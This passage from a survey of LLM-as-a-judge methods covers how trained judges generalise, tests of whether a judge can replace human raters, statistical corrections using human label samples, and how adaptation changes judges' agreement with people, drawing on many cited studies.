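Janusko and colleagues tested whether the toxicity judges had learned more than the patterns of one dataset by applying them to 940 texts from ToxiGen, a dataset of statements with human toxicity ratings. The trained vectors improved agreement for all four models. Qwen 3.5 9B did best, with an alpha of 0.619, followed by Llama 3.1 8B with 0.410. The texts were not customer conversations, so the training did transfer to some extent. However, the untrained judges again used the short rubric, and three of the four had a negative alpha, so part of what transferred may simply have been the knowledge that 5 means polite.

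### Early trained judges outside their own tests

The first specialist judges appeared in 2023, and their creators reported results close to those of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. PandaLM was trained on GPT-3.5's verdicts, and JudgeLM and Prometheus were trained on GPT-4's. These judges are now mainly of historical interest, but one objection to them still matters. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) ran each judge on the others' tests and argued that such judges do well only on material like their training data.

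| Judge | JudgeLM test, accuracy | PandaLM test, accuracy | Prometheus test, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM 7B | 82.4% | 68.2% | 0.398 |
| PandaLM 7B | 66.4% | 69.0% | 0.417 |
| Prometheus 13B | 54.2% | 45.3% | 0.864 |
| GPT-4 | 84.2% | 75.8% | 0.742 |

Prometheus had learned to score single answers, so for the first two tests the researchers had it score both answers and compared the scores. Prometheus beat GPT-4 on its own test but fell far behind on the others. On the PandaLM test, the only one with human labels, GPT-4 beat even PandaLM and came close to the best trained judge from 2025. JudgeLRM 3B reached 77.7% on this test. Chen and colleagues report that it surpassed GPT-4, but they compare it with an older GPT-4 figure of 66.5%.

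LLMBar is a harder test because, in its adversarial parts, the worse answer looks better on the surface, for instance by being longer or more fluent. The trained judges, including a fourth called Auto-J, chose correctly between 17% and 47% of the time, which is worse than guessing. GPT-4 scored between 64% and 77%.

New instructions barely affected the trained judges. When Huang and colleagues asked Auto-J to check answers for factual errors, its accuracy was 58.3%, compared with 59.6% with its original general prompt. Adding demonstrations lowered JudgeLM's accuracy on the PandaLM test from 68.2% to 41.1%. This drop is weaker evidence than it seems, because demonstrations also lowered GPT-4's accuracy, from 75.8% to 64.9%.

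The researchers conclude that training turned the judges into classifiers for a single task. As evidence, they trained DeBERTa, a much smaller model that cannot write text, on the same data. It reached 81.3% on the JudgeLM test, compared with 82.4% for a 7B language model. Because a model that only outputs labels did almost as well, the larger model's ability to follow instructions probably contributed little to its score.

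Supporters of training can reply that a company with one stable rating task doesn't need a general judge. Huang and colleagues partly agree, and propose sending GPT-4 only the half of the items that the trained judge is least certain about. Across four tests, this raised JudgeLM's average from 69.7% to 77.5%, while GPT-4 averaged 78.9% when it judged every item. The method measures certainty from the trained judge's token probabilities.

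### Newer judges and new material

Judges trained with reinforcement learning do much better on unfamiliar tests, but the improvement is uneven. Whitehouse and colleagues trained a judge, J1, on 22,000 pairs of answers that contained no human judgments. To create a bad answer, they had a model respond to an altered version of the question, or kept a wrong solution to a maths problem. They tested J1 on several benchmarks.

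| Benchmark | Llama 3.3 70B, untrained | J1 70B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human votes from Chatbot Arena | 65.9% | 66.3% | 68.0% |
| Answers with a checkable result | 65.7% | 72.9% | 76.5% |
| RewardBench | 85.4% | 93.3% | 90.6% |
| RM-Bench | 69.5% | 82.7% | 88.6% |
| JudgeBench | 48.6% | 60.0% | 68.9% |

Training greatly improved J1's ability to recognise correct answers but hardly changed its agreement with human votes. A smaller J1, based on an 8B model, gained 3.9 points in agreement, but it started from only 56.4%. These results are unsurprising, because training rewarded the judge for spotting flawed answers and gave it no examples of human preferences. A high score on RewardBench or JudgeBench may therefore not mean that a judge matches human preferences.

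DeepSeek-R1, a much larger general model from January 2025, beat J1 on four of the five tests without being trained as a judge. The objection from 2024 therefore still applied to general use a year later, although J1 costs far less to run. A strong starting model helps too. In *RM-R1*, a 32B judge trained from an ordinary Qwen model scored 79.1% on RM-Bench, which tests whether judges notice small errors and ignore style. A smaller 14B judge scored 81.5% when trained from a Qwen model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output.

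Training on human preferences can work for a specific kind of text. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) includes a trained judge of creative writing that agreed with readers' votes on 79% of held-out pairs of stories. The judge's creators point out that these stories came from the original dataset, so the figure doesn't show that people would agree with the judge about stories by another model trained to get high ratings from it.

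Some evidence suggests that trained judges can apply new rubrics. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a 1.7B judge learned to decide whether answers met individual criteria for science questions, and it kept much of its accuracy on criteria for medical questions. The target in both cases was a larger judge's verdict, so the test doesn't show how well the small judge would agree with doctors. The researchers expect that dialogue and safety-critical work may need further calibration.

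Trained judges can do worse on new questions and new models' answers even when the task stays the same. Singh and colleagues trained three models to judge whether answers to maths problems were correct. With every training method, judges trained on answers from older, weaker models did worse on answers from newer, stronger ones. Retraining on the newer answers helped in every case, by up to 7.6 points with DPO but only slightly with supervised fine-tuning. Nearly all the judges also did worse on questions that were not in the training data than on new answers to questions that were. Because the questions had objectively correct answers, changing human taste cannot explain the losses.

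## The case for keeping human raters

Supporters of keeping human raters accept that an adapted judge can reduce how many human ratings a project needs. They object to using it as a full replacement, because agreement on a few hundred labelled items is weak evidence about unlabelled ones, and because people disagree about the right verdict. Google, which sells judge models, similarly advises teams to check a judge against experts with chance-corrected measures such as kappa, as Lagonsin reported in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (2026).

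A judge that usually agrees with people can still rank two chatbots in the wrong order, as Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. Suppose a judge agrees with people on 85% of each chatbot's answers. If all its mistakes on the first chatbot are too lenient, and that chatbot satisfies people 60% of the time, it gets a score of 75%. If all its mistakes on the second are too harsh, that chatbot's score is 15 points too low. The judge is therefore certain to rank them correctly only if they truly differ by more than 30 points. Few judges make such one-sided mistakes, but the agreement rate alone can't rule it out.

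### Which human judgment counts

Suppose five people rate a reply 1, 1, 5, 5 and 5. The majority score is 5 and the mean is 3.4. A judge that gives the reply a 5 matches the majority but is 1.6 points off the mean, while a judge that gives it a 3 is only 0.4 points off the mean, although nobody chose 3. If the target is the score of one rater picked at random, the first judge is right 60% of the time, and no single score could do better. None of these targets reflects the fact that two of the five people gave the reply a 1. To check whether the judge reproduces that disagreement, researchers would have to compare the spread of its scores over many runs with the spread of the human scores.

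The right target for a judge depends on what the labels are for. People who train or evaluate a model usually need one label per item, so they care about what the raters have in common, as Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) point out in *ALTRA-TEST*. But a study of what different groups find offensive has to measure the disagreement, so a judge that always matched the majority would be useless for it.

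Some disagreement between raters comes from the form they fill in. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) compares forms that force raters to choose one answer with forms that let them mark every answer they consider reasonable. On a forced-choice form, a rater who finds both "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable must pick one, and another rater with the same view may pick the other. Their labels then conflict even though they agree, and a judge trained or tuned on those labels is partly fitted to arbitrary choices.

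Items that people disagree on can also make a judge look better than it is. If two people label an item differently, their agreement on it is zero, so a judge can't agree with them less than they agree with each other. *Beyond correlation* (2024) therefore sorts items by how much people agreed. It found a gap between judges and people even on items where people agreed perfectly. Judges that had learned the majority view would have shown no gap there. The paper concludes that judges appear to match the human majority largely because the labels are noisy.

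### Holding out one rater

Studies often measure a judge's agreement with the majority or average of several raters, then compare it with the agreement between two raters. This gives the judge an easier target than the raters had. Suppose three people label items yes or no, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Any two of them agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of items. Their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time, because the other two usually outvote a rater who makes a mistake.

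Now take a judge that is right 75% of the time, less often than any of the three.

| Agreement with | A rater (80% right) | The judge (75% right) |
|---|---|---|
| One other rater | 68.0% | 65.0% |
| The majority of all three | 84.0% | 69.8% |

A fair comparison holds out one rater and measures how often that person and the judge each agree with the remaining two. In this example, the held-out rater matches each of the others on 68% of items and the judge matches them on 65%, so the judge falls short of human level. A researcher who compared the judge's 69.8% with the raters' 68% would wrongly conclude that the judge had reached human level. Comparing both with the majority inflates the raters' score to 84%, because each rater's own vote helps decide the majority.

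*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 judges against an easy target and a fairer one. Three experts and all the judges scored 1,994 answers as 0, 0.5 or 1 by comparing each with a reference answer. The easy target was a correlation of at least 0.80 between a judge's scores and the average of the three experts' scores, and 36 judges reached it. The fairer target used kappa, calculated between the judge and each expert separately. Pairs of experts had an average kappa of 0.801. A judge passed if its own average was less than one standard deviation below that, and 27 did.

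The count of 27 judges is uncertain because it depends on the chosen limit and on a standard deviation calculated from only three pairs of experts. A limit of half a standard deviation would have passed 18 judges, and a limit of 1.96 standard deviations would have passed 33. Han's team also recalculated the human average for each judge's group, so Qwen 3 30B, with a kappa of 0.780, counted as almost exactly average. Only five of the 27 judges reached the experts' overall figure of 0.801.

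Four judges agreed with the experts clearly more than the experts agreed with one another. Han and colleagues can't tell whether these judges are more reliable than people or oversimplify difficult cases. In the example above, a judge that was always right would match each rater on 80% of items, while the raters would match each other on 68%. But a judge that merely repeats the most common opinion can also agree with the raters more than they agree with one another.

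### The alternative annotator test

In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) turned the held-out comparison into a statistical test with a yes-or-no result. The test needs at least three raters and, they estimate, 50 to 100 items.

The test starts by holding out one rater, say Anna. For each item, it measures how well the judge's label and Anna's each match the other raters' labels. For categories, this is the share of the other raters who chose the same label, and for scores it is the distance from their scores. The test then computes $\rho^f$, the share of items on which the judge did at least as well as Anna, and $\rho^h$, the share on which Anna did at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.

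Suppose that on 100 items the judge is closer to the others 15 times, Anna is closer 20 times, and they tie 65 times. Then $\rho^f$ is 0.80 and $\rho^h$ is 0.85. Anna did slightly better, but she also costs more, so the test gives the judge an allowance, $\varepsilon$. The judge beats Anna if a paired t-test supports

$$\rho^f > \rho^h - \varepsilon$$

"Beating" a rater here means being not much worse at a lower price. Calderon and colleagues set the allowance at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. In the example, the p-value is about 0.007 with an allowance of 0.2 and about 0.20 with an allowance of 0.1. The judge would therefore beat Anna if she were an expert but not if she were a crowd worker who had given the same labels.

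The program repeats the comparison, holding out each rater in turn, and tightens the threshold to allow for the number of tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the raters.

Calderon's team tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets with between 3 and 50 raters each. With a plain prompt, judges passed in 25 of the 56 combinations of model and dataset. All six passed on assigning star ratings to restaurant reviews, and none passed on MT-Bench or SummEval. Results also varied within a dataset. On photographs of skin lesions, every judge passed on questions about colour but did poorly on those about shape, such as whether a border was irregular. When rating emotional support for queer teenagers, every judge passed on sensitivity, but none passed on four of the ten qualities.

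A judge can fail a test against human experts because there are too few labels to show how good it is. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o matched the experts' majority on 68% of items, while the experts agreed with each other on 66%. This usual but unfair comparison puts GPT-4o at human level, yet it beat none of the three experts in the test. With only about 82 items per expert, the test could have failed a judge that was about as good as they were.

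The researchers also compare judges by averaging $\rho^f$ over all raters, but this measure showed a weakness on SummEval. Mistral 7B had the highest average, 0.62, although its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the human ones. GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.54 but an average of only 0.48. Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to imbalanced labels, which favour a judge that almost always gives the most common score.

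With four demonstrations in the prompt, the share of raters that GPT-4o mini beat on SummEval rose from 0 to 0.77, averaged over repeated draws of three raters and 100 items. The researchers think the demonstrations brought its scores closer to the human distribution, so a score mapping might have worked too. But on the teenagers' dataset, the same technique cut GPT-4o's share from 0.55 to 0.03.

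### A test without shared raters

The alternative annotator test requires the same people to label every item, but crowd workers often label only a few, and many datasets don't record who gave which label. The AltRA-Test, which Omar and colleagues released in November 2026, drops this requirement. Eleven of the 20 datasets they used would not have qualified for the older test.

Their program draws a random set of items, with repeats allowed, and picks three human labels for each. It calculates the agreement among the labels with Krippendorff's alpha. Then it replaces one of the three labels on every item with the judge's label and calculates alpha again. It does this 300 times. The judge passes if, in at least 95% of the rounds, replacing a person lowers alpha by less than a tenth of the human disagreement:

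$$R_m > R_h - 0.1\,(1 - R_h)$$

Here $R_h$ is alpha for the three people and $R_m$ is alpha for two people and the judge. If $R_h$ is 0.60, $R_m$ has to stay above 0.56. If $R_h$ is 0.90, $R_m$ has to stay above 0.89, so the test is stricter where people find the task clear.

Omar's team tested 18 models on text, images, audio and video, with 300 items per dataset. When the judges reasoned step by step before answering, they passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset (35%). With each judge's best prompting technique, the figure rose to 95 (47%), though this gave each judge up to five chances to pass on the same items. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed on 16 of 20 datasets with at least one technique.

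The task mattered more than the choice of judge. Every judge passed the test on the restaurant reviews, but none did on a dataset about loneliness, where human raters had an alpha of 0.90 and no mixed panel got above 0.61.

One dataset of photographs, CIFAR-10H, also has official labels, so the researchers could check whether the test passes the right judges. People were correct about 94% of the time. The test passed eight of the nine combinations of judge and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 that were less accurate. This is good evidence that the test works, at least when there is a right answer.

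The table shows how often each prompting technique led to a pass. Zero-shot prompts contain no examples, few-shot prompts include some, chain-of-thought prompts instruct the judge to reason before answering, and the ensemble takes a majority vote over the other three.

| Judge | Datasets | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Chain-of-thought | Ensemble | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 | 65% | 80% | 60% | 70% | not tried |
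| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 20 | 55% | 50% | 65% | 65% | not tried |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 17 | 41% | 29% | 29% | 53% | not tried |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17 | 41% | 41% | 35% | 41% | not tried |
| Qwen 3 14B | 12 | 42% | 33% | 33% | 42% | 33% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 17 | 29% | 24% | 29% | 41% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 17% | 17% | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 17 | 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% |

Prompting made some difference to the stronger judges, but no technique helped all of them. With demonstrations, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 datasets instead of 13, while GPT-5.6 Luna passed on five instead of seven. The choice of technique made no difference to how often the two weakest judges in the table passed. Across all the models, the ensemble had the highest pass rate, at 41%, compared with 37% for zero-shot and 35% for both few-shot and chain-of-thought.

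GEPA, which did well in the studies of medical transcripts and agents' mistakes, did not raise the pass rate here. Judges passed 18.8% of the time with a GEPA prompt and 19.8% with chain-of-thought. This is evidence against prompt tuning, but it has limits. A prompt can improve a judge's agreement with people without improving it enough for the judge to pass, and pass rates don't show such gains. GEPA was also too expensive to run on the proprietary models, so we don't know from this study whether it would have helped the judges that came closest to people.

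Passing the AltRA-Test means less when human raters barely agree. In the researchers' simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once agreement between raters (alpha) fell below 0.1, because replacing one noisy label with another changes little. They recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Several of their preference datasets fall below that threshold, including one on synthetic speech with an alpha of 0.01.

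A judge can also pass by matching the majority while misjudging how a smaller group would rate. On DICES-350, where people from 13 overlapping demographic groups rated the safety of conversations, four judges passed when compared with the whole pool. When Omar and colleagues tested each group separately, only Gemma 3 12B passed for every group, and the other three failed for Latinx raters. Tests of this kind also cannot reveal mistakes that the judge and the human raters share.

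### Correcting an average with a human sample

Many projects need only an average, such as the share of a chatbot's answers that people would accept. A small sample of human ratings can correct this average even if the judge's individual verdicts stay wrong.

One method uses two properties of the judge. Its sensitivity is the share of good answers it accepts, and its specificity is the share of bad answers it rejects. With both known, the true rate is

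$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{judged rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Suppose the judge accepts 70% of answers, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. The true share of good answers is (0.70 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.67. As a check, if 200 of 300 answers are good, the judge accepts 180 of them and 30 of the 100 bad ones, for a total of 210, or 70%.

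Rogan and Gladen proposed the formula in 1978 for imperfect medical tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied it to language models and added confidence intervals. The intervals matter because sensitivity and specificity are estimated from a sample of human labels, and the formula's division magnifies any error in them.

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the human sample more directly. It takes the judge's average over a large number of unlabelled answers and adds the average difference between people and the judge on the labelled ones:

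$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde{s}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (s_j - \tilde{s}_j)$$

Here $\tilde{s}$ is the judge's verdict and $s$ the human one, with 1 for accept and 0 for reject. Suppose the judge accepts 70% of 10,000 unlabelled answers. On 200 labelled answers, it accepts 72% and people accept 69%. The judge's rate is 3 points too high on the labelled answers, so we subtract 3 points from 70% to get an estimate of 67%. A refined version takes a weighted average of this estimate and the plain human average, giving the judge less weight when its verdicts correlate weakly with people's.

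The table compares what each method achieves with 200 human labels and unlimited verdicts from the judge in the example. The figures follow from the variance formulas in the two papers by Lee and Dorner and leave out small-sample adjustments.

| Use of 200 human labels | 95% margin around 67% |
|---|---|
| Average the human labels and ignore the judge | ±6.5 points |
| Estimate sensitivity and specificity, then correct the judged rate | ±8.2 points |
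| Weighted prediction-powered inference | ±5.1 points |

With this judge, the sensitivity correction does worse than using no judge. Lee and colleagues calculate that if sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% before the correction can beat the human average. Even at 90%, it does so only when the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. They tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena and none was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1 mini was good enough.

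The sensitivity correction still works when the labelled sample contains a different share of good answers from the material under evaluation, whereas prediction-powered inference gives a biased estimate. A team could therefore label one set of answers and reuse it for every new chatbot, provided that the judge's accuracy on good answers and its accuracy on bad answers each stay the same from one chatbot to the next.

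That condition can fail badly. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Gemma 4 31B judge two models' answers to exam questions that have an answer key. The denominator in the formula, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, measures how well a judge tells good answers from bad, with 0 for a useless judge and 1 for a perfect one. It was 0.64 for one model's answers and 0.67 for the other's in mathematics, but 0.18 and 0.53 in biology. In biology, reusing one model's labels for both could lead to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was better. Fiedler recommends labelling some answers from each model before sharing labels between them, though this reduces the saving.

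### The limit on label savings

How many human labels a judge can save depends on the correlation $\rho$ between its verdicts and people's. Dorner and colleagues prove that the labels can count for at most

$$\tau = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

times their actual number, however many verdicts the judge gives. For the judge in the example, $\rho^2$ is about 0.38 and $\tau$ about 1.6, so 200 labels do the work of about 320.

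Their main theorem shows that if the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model's answers are, then $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5 and $\tau$ is at most 2. The judge can then save at most half of the human labels.

For example, suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a judge grades 90 of the 100 answers correctly. At best, the judge catches all ten of the model's mistakes, so its own ten errors must be correct answers that it rejects. Half of its rejections are then wrong, and $\tau$ is 1.8. If the judge instead misses five of the mistakes and rejects five correct answers, $\tau$ falls to about 1.25, and the judge would save only a fifth of the labels despite its 90% agreement.

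The theorem applies when each verdict is either right or wrong, people label a random sample, and the estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average. The method also can't use the content of the questions to predict where the judge will fail. For graded verdicts, Dorner's team prove a similar limit, but only for prediction-powered inference. Choosing more carefully which items to label could help a little, though in their tests it rarely raised the saving above half.

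The theorem's most important condition is that the judge is no better than the model it evaluates. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from 2 to 4. The theorem therefore applies mainly when people evaluate the newest models with older ones. It doesn't apply when a company uses a strong model to check a cheap chatbot, or when checking an answer is much easier than producing one.

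In practice, the savings were often small even where the theorem didn't apply. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, $\tau$ stayed below 2 even when GPT-4 judged the weaker Llama 3 70B. It exceeded 2 only when the leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge and experts' preferences as the target, $\tau$ came close to 2 for some models but never exceeded it. Judges have become stronger since these tests, but the models they evaluate have also improved.

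### Rankings and filters

People who would rely more on judges can reply that much of this concerns precise averages, which many users don't need. A developer choosing between two chatbots wants to know which is better. If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 for both, chatbots with true rates of 60% and 70% get judged rates of 66% and 72%, which narrows the gap but keeps the order right.

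The best evidence for this reply comes from research on search engines. Researchers compare search systems by having assessors mark which documents are relevant to each query. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) summarises several studies in which language models replaced the assessors. The models' labels differed from people's on individual documents but produced similar rankings of the systems. In Brazilian Portuguese, the rankings were similar for measures that reward placing relevant documents near the top, but not for the share of the first ten results that are relevant or the share of all relevant documents that appear in those ten.

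*LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) argues that a judge's rankings will match people's only as long as nobody exploits the judge. A search system can use a language model to rank its results, which is the same task as judging relevance. If that model resembles the judge, the judge will rate the results highly even if people would not. The WaterlooClarke team deliberately submitted results of this kind to a comparison of search systems. The more developers tune their systems to score well with a judge, the less we can rely on past agreement between its rankings and people's.

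Rankings are also unreliable when the systems are close in quality. Dorner and colleagues graded ten leading models on MMLU with Llama 3 70B's answers in place of the answer key. Llama was right on 79% of the questions, yet the order of the ten models changed substantially. A judge that can tell a good system from a poor one may still fail to tell the best from the second best.

The argument for judges as filters is stronger. In the example with 300 answers, the judge accepts 210, of which 180 are good. Filtering raises the share of good answers from 67% to 86% without further human work. Whether that is enough depends on how much harm it does to accept 30 bad answers and reject 20 good ones. Users can also split the work between the judge and people. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) describes a method that uses a few human ratings to estimate how confident the judge is in each verdict, so that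 people need to label only the uncertain cases. This will not catch the judge's confident mistakes, so someone still has to check a random sample of its confident verdicts.

Finally, some judges do pass the tests for replacing a rater, and those results should count. But a pass applies only to one judge on one task, and the test requires at least three human labels on each of about 100 items. Those labels come from the same pool of raters that the judge would replace, so a team that dismissed its raters after a pass would have nobody to label items for a new test when the task or the judge changed.

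## Whether adaptation changes the judge's ranking or only its scale

Much of the dispute over how to adapt a judge is a factual disagreement about whether judges mostly make scale errors or ranking errors. A simple score mapping is enough to fix scale errors, but to fix ranking errors, the judge has to start responding to different features of the text.

Rank correlation is the natural test of whether adaptation changes a judge's ranking. It didn't change when Subasic and colleagues corrected their judges' scores, but a mapping can lower it by giving different scores the same value. In *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), a correction turned many of Gemini 2.5 Flash's 5s into 4s on one set of summaries, and Kendall's rank correlation with human scores fell from 0.62 to 0.54.

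### The evidence for scale errors

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) argues that judges and people differ mostly in their baselines. Metrics that people scored highly also tended to get high scores from the judges, even when the numbers differed, so the paper recommends calibrating the judges to a human baseline. But this shows agreement only on how the metrics rank against each other. A judge could correctly give voice agents higher average scores for politeness than for accuracy and still be unable to tell which calls went badly.

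*A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) compares one person's ratings with an LLM judge's on 20 pairs of code samples. Each pair contains code that a decompiler reconstructed from a compiled program and the same code after a language model tidied it. Both raters preferred the tidied version in at least 18 pairs, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.77, but the judge's gap between the two versions was 2.8 times as wide as the person's. The raters therefore agreed that tidying helps but not on how much. Some of the 0.77 probably reflects the obvious difference between raw and tidied code, so it is weak evidence that the judge could rank 20 tidied programs correctly.

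*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* found correlations between judges and experts of 0.40 to 0.94 across 13 studies, with a median of 0.69. A correlation of 0.69 leaves room for many ranking errors, but it also reflects disagreement among the experts, so researchers have to compare it with the correlation among the experts themselves.

### Measuring disagreement as an angle

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, by Mukherjee and colleagues at Microsoft Research, makes that comparison. It covers 42 judges, of which 15 are unmodified models and 27 are variants with extra training, demonstrations or both. They scored answers to questions in Indian languages from two collections:

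- The cultural collection has 1,182 answers in eight languages about health, finance and everyday life. Three people rated every answer, and five unmodified models judged them.
- The community-health collection has answers to medical questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. The main analysis uses 405 of them, which people and judges marked "yes", "somewhat" or "no" for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness.

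The researchers treat a rater's scores as an arrow in space, with one dimension per answer. After they subtract each rater's average score, the angle between two arrows depends only on the Pearson correlation, $r$, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line:

$$\cos\theta = |r|$$

An angle of 0° means that the two raters' scores follow a straight line exactly, and 90° means that they are unrelated. A correlation of 0.5 gives an angle of 60°. If a judge adds a point to every score or doubles every gap between scores, the angle stays the same, so it leaves out the simplest scale errors. (The formula also ignores the sign of $r$, so a judge that reads the scale upside down can get a good angle.)

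Some scale errors are less regular. For example, a judge might compress only the top scores. To allow for this, Mukherjee and colleagues adjusted each judge's scores to match the distribution of human scores, while keeping the judge's order. The average angles changed by at most 0.31°, so misuse of the scale explains almost none of the disagreement that the angles measure.

### Verifiable and subjective rubrics

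The researchers call one of the cultural collection's three rubrics verifiable and the other two subjective. The verifiable one, "task quality", covers whether an answer does what the question required. Of the subjective ones, "linguistic acceptability" covers whether the language sounds natural to a native speaker, and "hallucinations" covers whether the answer contains unsupported claims. The table shows average correlations between pairs of raters.

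| Rubric | Two judges | Judge and person | Two people | Judge and person, as a share of two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.418 | 0.474 | 88% |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.207 | 0.357 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.364 | 66% |

On the two subjective rubrics, judges agree with each other about as much as people agree with each other, but they agree with people much less. When several judges give an answer the same score, they may be applying a standard that people don't share, so their agreement isn't a reliable sign of accuracy.

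The comparison with a held-out rater shows the same pattern. On task quality, the average judge was 60.7° from the mean of two raters and the held-out rater 56.4°, but the best judge was closer than the held-out rater. The angles for the average judge and the held-out rater were 75.4° and 64.4° on linguistic acceptability and 73.1° and 63.8° on hallucinations, and no judge matched the held-out rater on either.

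Examples from the study suggest what the judges miss. All five judges and all three people gave the same score to an answer about which documents are needed to open a bank account. Another question was how to complain about a local health centre that demanded money for treatment. According to the researchers, judges reward medically and procedurally complete answers, while people also consider that the patient may fear retaliation and has nowhere else to go. The researchers offer these hand-picked cases only as illustrations.

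The judges also made scale errors. On task quality, the spread of their scores was only 69% of the human spread, even though their ordering was nearly as good as a person's. A score mapping would suit that rubric well but do much less for the other two.

The difference may be between what a judge can check from its own knowledge and what it can't, rather than between verifiable and subjective questions. Whether an answer contains unsupported claims sounds like a question of fact, yet the judges did badly on it. The study also has only one verifiable rubric, although the result held in all three subject areas. Han and colleagues provide some support, since half of their 54 judges passed a test against experts when everyone had a reference answer to compare with.

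Low agreement among people accounts for some of the pattern. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that judges' scores correlated more strongly with human ones on the qualities that people agreed about. In the Microsoft study, too, agreement among the raters predicted how far the judges were from them. But noisy raters can't be the whole explanation, because the figures in the last column of the table are already divided by agreement between people.

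Mukherjee and colleagues also tested how well a regression on all the judges' scores could predict the human scores. It explained 45% of the variance in the average human score on task quality, 20% on linguistic acceptability and 21% on hallucinations. They call the rest "unrecoverable", but part of it is noise in the human ratings. When three raters correlate at 0.36 with one another, no predictor can explain more than about 63% of the variance in their average. The regression therefore explained about a third of the explainable variance on the subjective rubrics, and about 60% on task quality. A correction that uses only the judges' scores is unlikely to do better.

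### Larger panels of judges

Averaging several judges is a popular remedy that requires no access to weights, and it works to the extent that the judges make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that judges come to share mistakes because each marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given that answer itself. As a result, each judge in the study overrated models less accurate than itself.

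The next table shows the angle to the average of two human raters for panels of different sizes in the Microsoft study.

| Rubric | 1 judge | 2 judges | 5 judges | Unlimited (estimate) | 1 held-out person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 60.7° | 55.5° | 51.2° | 50.0° | 56.4° |
| Linguistic acceptability | 75.4° | 71.2° | 67.6° | 66.5° | 64.4° |
| Hallucinations | 73.1° | 69.1° | 65.5° | 64.6° | 63.8° |

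Two judges were enough to outperform a person on task quality, but five did not outperform a person on the subjective rubrics, and the researchers estimate that no number of judges would.

That estimate is probably too pessimistic. It assumes that each new judge brings about 60% of the improvement of the one before. The usual formula for an average of $k$ judges gives a slower decline:

$$r_k = \frac{r\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{1+(k-1)c}}$$

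Here $r$ is one judge's correlation with the human reference and $c$ is the correlation between two judges. For hallucinations, $r$ is 0.29 and $c$ is 0.35. With five judges, the formula gives 65.2°, close to the measured 65.5°. By the same formula, about eight judges would match the held-out person, and adding more would bring the angle down toward a limit of 60.5°. For linguistic acceptability the limit is 65.0°, just short of the person's level.

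However, comparison with one person is a lenient test for a large panel. By the same reasoning, the average of two new human raters would be about 58° from the reference on both rubrics, closer than any number of such judges could get. The study's main point therefore still holds that adding judges of the same kind reduces random error but not the bias they share.

### Training and demonstrations on the health answers

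Mukherjee and colleagues used the community-health answers to compare several ways of adapting the same three open models: Sarvam-M (24 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (27 billion) and Aya Expanse (32 billion). Fine-tuning used 5,683 human ratings, and preference optimisation used 2,935 human choices between two answers. Prompting with demonstrations used up to three human-rated answers for each language and rubric. None of the training questions appeared in the test.

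The table shows the correlation with human scores, pooled over the four rubrics. For methods with several versions, it shows the one that did best on the test, which makes the trained judges look slightly better than they are.

| Adaptation | Sarvam-M | Gemma 3 | Aya Expanse | Reported mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.106 | 0.124 | 0.011 | 0.081 |
| Demonstrations in the prompt | 0.184 | 0.166 | 0.019 | 0.122 |
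| Fine-tuning | 0.127 | 0.164 | 0.098 | 0.129 |
| Fine-tuning, then preference optimisation | 0.136 | 0.155 | 0.107 | 0.132 |
| Fine-tuning on prompts with demonstrations | 0.177 | not tried | not tried | |
| Preference-trained judge with demonstrations in the prompt | 0.184 | not tried | not tried | |

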